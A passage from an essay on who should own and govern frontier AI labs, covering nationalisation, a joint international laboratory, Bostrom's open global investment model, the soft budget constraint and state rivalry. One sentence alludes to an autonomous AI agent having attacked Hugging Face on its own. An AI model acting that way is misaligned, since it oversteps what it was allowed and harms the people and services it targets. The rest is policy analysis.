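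In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders (2026) want the government to nationalise the two labs if they fail financially. The labs' research would go to national laboratories overseen by Congress, and their computing to local or regional utilities, like those that supply water. The public would limit training according to its costs and benefits, instead of paying for what they call "perpetually dueling training runs". The nationalised labs, at least, would then have the kind of ex ante coordination Dobb had in mind.

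They also want the most important models to be open, which would rule out a recall if it means publishing the weights.

Schneier and Sanders wrote in August, when Nvidia's and SpaceX's shares were falling. Anthropic listed successfully three months later, and the condition they set is now far from being met. If it were met, their plan would be expensive. Anthropic's computing commitments for the next twelve months alone would take more than a third of Congress's research portfolio of about $200 billion, although a bankruptcy court could cancel some of them. The plan would also cut researchers' pay to civil-service levels. Schneier and Sanders say those who object can go elsewhere. Many probably would if Google and Meta were still hiring.

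Other writers want governments to build a laboratory together, on the model of CERN, the particle physics centre near Geneva. CERN's member states pay roughly in proportion to their national incomes, and each has one vote on its council. A similar body for AI could decide how much to invest and what to release. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, expects it to be slow to set up and hard to secure, because staff from all over the world, perhaps with diplomatic protection, would have access to its secrets. Funding is another obstacle, since CERN spends less than $2 billion a year and Anthropic's computing commitments for the coming year are more than thirty times that.

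A joint laboratory would not by itself stop anyone else from building AI. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* argues that most of the gains depend on a monopoly and on preventing the leading country from becoming a dictatorship. It favors the model of Intelsat, the satellite consortium that governments set up in the 1960s, in which a member's votes depended largely on how much it invested in and used the system. Bostrom knew of no international body running a frontier AI project in 2025.

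### Open global investment

Bostrom calls his own proposal "basically the status quo". One or more private companies would develop AGI and sell shares to people and governments worldwide, including in rival countries. A single country might own up to 20%. Some shares could carry ten or a thousand times the normal number of votes, and the company could reserve these for citizens of countries that accept common rules on responsible AI.

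The companies would keep choosing their own investments and products. The host government could still block a release, or halt work on stronger models until a company met its safety standards. In return, it would promise not to nationalise the companies or tax them punitively. Investors might not believe this promise, so Bostrom suggests ways to deter the government from breaking it. A company could put some of its data centres abroad. It could also design data centres to run only while enough countries kept sending an electronic signature, so that two-thirds of those countries, acting together, could shut them down.

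Bostrom argues that this would be fairer than nationalisation by the United States, which would exclude the 95.8% of people who live elsewhere. He compares the two using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0, when everyone has the same, to 1, when one person has everything. He estimates that the coefficient for worldwide share ownership is about 0.90 to 0.92. For an American lab owned equally by all Americans, it would be 0.96.

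The comparison is a fair answer to anyone who thinks nationalisation would spread the money more evenly across the world. It is less useful for judging release decisions, because large shareholders would still gain millions from a project that harmed everyone a little. Owning shares also doesn't guarantee influence. Anthropic's listing in November moved it towards Bostrom's model, since many more people can now buy shares, but outside shareholders elect none of its directors. The model would also protect the fortunes of founders and early investors, and ordinary taxes could recover only part of that money. This is hard to accept for anyone who thinks those people made the world less safe.

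| Proposal | Who receives the profits | Who directs investment | Who decides on releases | Does it coordinate investment between labs? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roemer's coupons | All adults, through funds | Firms and public banks | Firms | Only if the banks compare the firms' plans |
| Sanders's fund | Half goes to the fund | Boards, on which the fund could block large contracts | Mostly executives | No, the bill forbids it |
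| Federal stakes | The government, in part | Companies, unless the terms include a veto | Companies, unless the terms include a veto | No |
| Purpose trusts | Each trust's cause | Each trust | Each trust | No |
| Nationalisation after failure | The public | Congress and the utilities | The national laboratories | Yes, between the nationalised labs |
| Joint laboratory | Member states | Their council | Their council | Yes, if members close their other labs |
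| Open global investment | Shareholders worldwide | Companies | Companies, subject to the host government | Only if there is a single company |

In the single-company version of Bostrom's model, the government would help one firm buy its competitors and would waive competition law. Bostrom takes no position on whether one company is better than several. Like nationalisation or a joint laboratory, this version would coordinate investment by leaving fewer separate decision-makers. That would avoid duplicate training runs but also end the independent experiments that Hayek valued. Sanders's fund, an Intel-style stake and Bostrom's version with many companies mainly change who gets the returns.

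Weisskopf suggested public management for industries with large economies of scale or extensive effects on outsiders, and worker control for other industries. AI labs have both features, so by his rule they would be publicly managed. He also pointed out that a public firm left to itself may pursue its own interest against everyone else's. The government would then have to regulate it much as it regulates private firms.

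### New owners, same technology

In *Socialism After AI*, published in The Ideas Letter, the writer Evgeny Morozov says he thinks most socialist plans for AI start too late, because they treat technology as neutral equipment that capitalists misuse and a better society could simply redirect. He mainly criticizes the economist Aaron Benanav, who would replace the profit objective with several goals, such as sustainability, free time and the quality of work. Democratic boards would weigh these goals and divide investment among projects, a little like Devine's committees.

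Morozov replies that companies have already built their purposes into the product. They chose a conversational style that encourages attachment, and closed, general-purpose models that people reach through distant data centres. People's values also change as they use AI, so a board cannot settle the values first and then apply them to the technology. He would rather have many public experiments, such as a city training an open model on its own documents or archivists building one for endangered languages.

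He is right that a nationalised OpenAI could keep selling the same chatbot. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) gives a more concrete idea of what a different technology might be. It proposes favouring AI that people use as a tool over agents that act by themselves, and capping the resources that AI consumes. The preference for tools also matters for safety, since software that cannot act without a person's instruction could hardly have attacked Hugging Face on its own.

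Morozov is less convincing when he says that better procedures cannot solve the problem of changing values. People do not have to agree on what AI should do for education before they forbid a model that helps attackers break into hospitals. His local models would probably do little harm, but they would not restrain the frontier labs unless the public stopped using the labs' products.

### Who pays for failure?

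The Hungarian economist János Kornai gave the best-known explanation of why state firms waste money. In *Economics of Shortage* (1980), he described firms with a "soft budget constraint", meaning that they expect the state to cover their losses through subsidies, cheap loans or tax relief. He and Ágnes Matits later found from the accounts of Hungarian state firms that taxes and subsidies removed most of the difference between profitable and unprofitable ones. Managers therefore had little reason to avoid bad investments.

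Suppose a data centre costs $60 billion and has an even chance of bringing in $100 billion or nothing. On average it loses $10 billion, so a manager who has to bear the losses should not build it. If the state will cover the whole loss with probability q, building pays as long as

30q > 10,

so a one-in-three chance of rescue is enough to tempt the manager. A public lab would be especially likely to expect a rescue if ministers had called it vital to national security.

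Sanders's bill forbids the fund from bailing out a failing company, but a later Congress could use other money or repeal the rule. Schneier and Sanders would let investors lose everything before the state took over, so private owners, at least, could not count on a rescue. Once the labs were public, however, the belief that they are "too valuable to let die" would make the government more willing to cover their losses.

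Weisskopf replied to Kornai that public firms should be as independent of officials as possible, and should get subsidies only under a general policy, never because a manager had asked for help. He thought democracy would make collusion between managers and officials harder than it had been in Eastern Europe. He also observed that large private companies seek favours from government too. OpenAI's finance chief suggested in November 2025 that the government might backstop loans for AI infrastructure, though she soon said the company was not asking for this. Kornai's objection therefore partly applies to private labs as well. But Weisskopf admitted that there was no good historical example of democratic market socialism, so his confidence in democracy rested mostly on argument.

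Włodzimierz Brus and Kazimierz Łaski, two Polish economists who had once hoped to reform socialism, doubted that public firms could be independent. In *From Marx to the Market* (1989), they argued that firms need a capital market as well as a market for goods to be autonomous. If the state owns all the firms and hands out their capital, it decides which of them grow, and their managers will attend to officials before customers. A capital market lets firms raise money from people who do not answer to the same owner. Brus and Łaski accepted that an economy with such a market might have little left that was distinctively socialist.

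Roemer's coupons are meant to meet this objection, because the coupon price of a firm's shares would show what people thought of its prospects. But firms would still get their money from public banks, so their funding would depend on how well those banks resisted politicians. The objection matters less for Sanders's fund, which leaves private investors with the other half of each company. It applies fully to the national laboratories, which would depend on Congress for their budgets. Schneier and Sanders might not mind, since they want the public to limit training. Brus and Łaski treated a loss of autonomy as a defect, but it may be an advantage when a lab is about to build something dangerous.

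### The state as owner and regulator

A government that owns half of a lab also loses money when it delays a model. The federal corporate tax takes 21 cents of each dollar of profit, and owning half of the rest would raise the government's claim to about 60 cents. In the earlier example of one more safety test, the fund would bear half of the shareholders' $2.6 billion cost, but the public would gain far more, so a government that weighed everyone's interests would still order the test. An official whose job was to keep up the yearly payments might not order it. Voters who relied on their $1,000 could also punish a government that reduced it.

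American Action Forum expects the companies to exploit this position. They could use the government's seats on their boards to lobby for rules that keep out competitors, or to win public contracts. Separating ownership from regulation is a partial remedy. Until 2010, the US Minerals Management Service both collected revenue from offshore oil drilling and regulated its safety. The government split up the agency after the Deepwater Horizon disaster killed eleven workers that year. An AI regulator would similarly need to have its own staff and budget and receive no share of the fund's income.

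Separate agencies may still answer to the same president. Under Sanders's bill, the president would choose all seven commissioners from lists drawn up by the Senate majority leader and the Speaker of the House, and the Senate would have to approve each choice. A party that held all three offices would control every list, though its members could fill at most four of the seven seats. The president could dismiss commissioners only for serious failings, but the Supreme Court has narrowed such protections against dismissal since 2020.

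Full nationalisation would concentrate power further. Bostrom points out that only a handful of members of Congress knew about the Manhattan Project, and that Harry Truman learned of it only after he became president. A government with sole control of advanced AI could use it for surveillance, propaganda and policing, and would need fewer people's cooperation to do so. Bostrom would rather have a company and a government that can each obstruct the other.

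Supporters of public ownership can answer that power over AI is already concentrated in a few unelected founders. That is a good reason to limit the founders' power, but not to give all of it to a president. Purpose trusts would divide control more widely, and Sanders's bill at least requires the commission to publish its votes every three months.

### Rivalry between states

Public ownership in one country would not cover foreign labs, and it could make the race against them more hostile, because a government may fear for its country's survival if it loses, whereas a company would lose money. In the simplest version of the race model, two states that would each regard the other's victory as a disaster take no more care than five firms with 40% as much enmity. Merging the American labs into one public project therefore might not improve safety if it persuaded China's government to treat AI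 as a military contest.

A joint laboratory would avoid this only if the rivals joined. The Soviet Union stayed out of Intelsat and built a competing network, Intersputnik, with other socialist countries. Bostrom hopes that shares could give rivals a reason to relax, because they would profit from a success abroad instead of losing everything. He concedes that today's investment opportunities are far from sufficient for that, though they might make a rival's own project a little smaller or less urgent. A Chinese state fund that owned a fifth of an American lab would receive a fifth of its dividends, but Washington could still stop the lab from selling China its best models.
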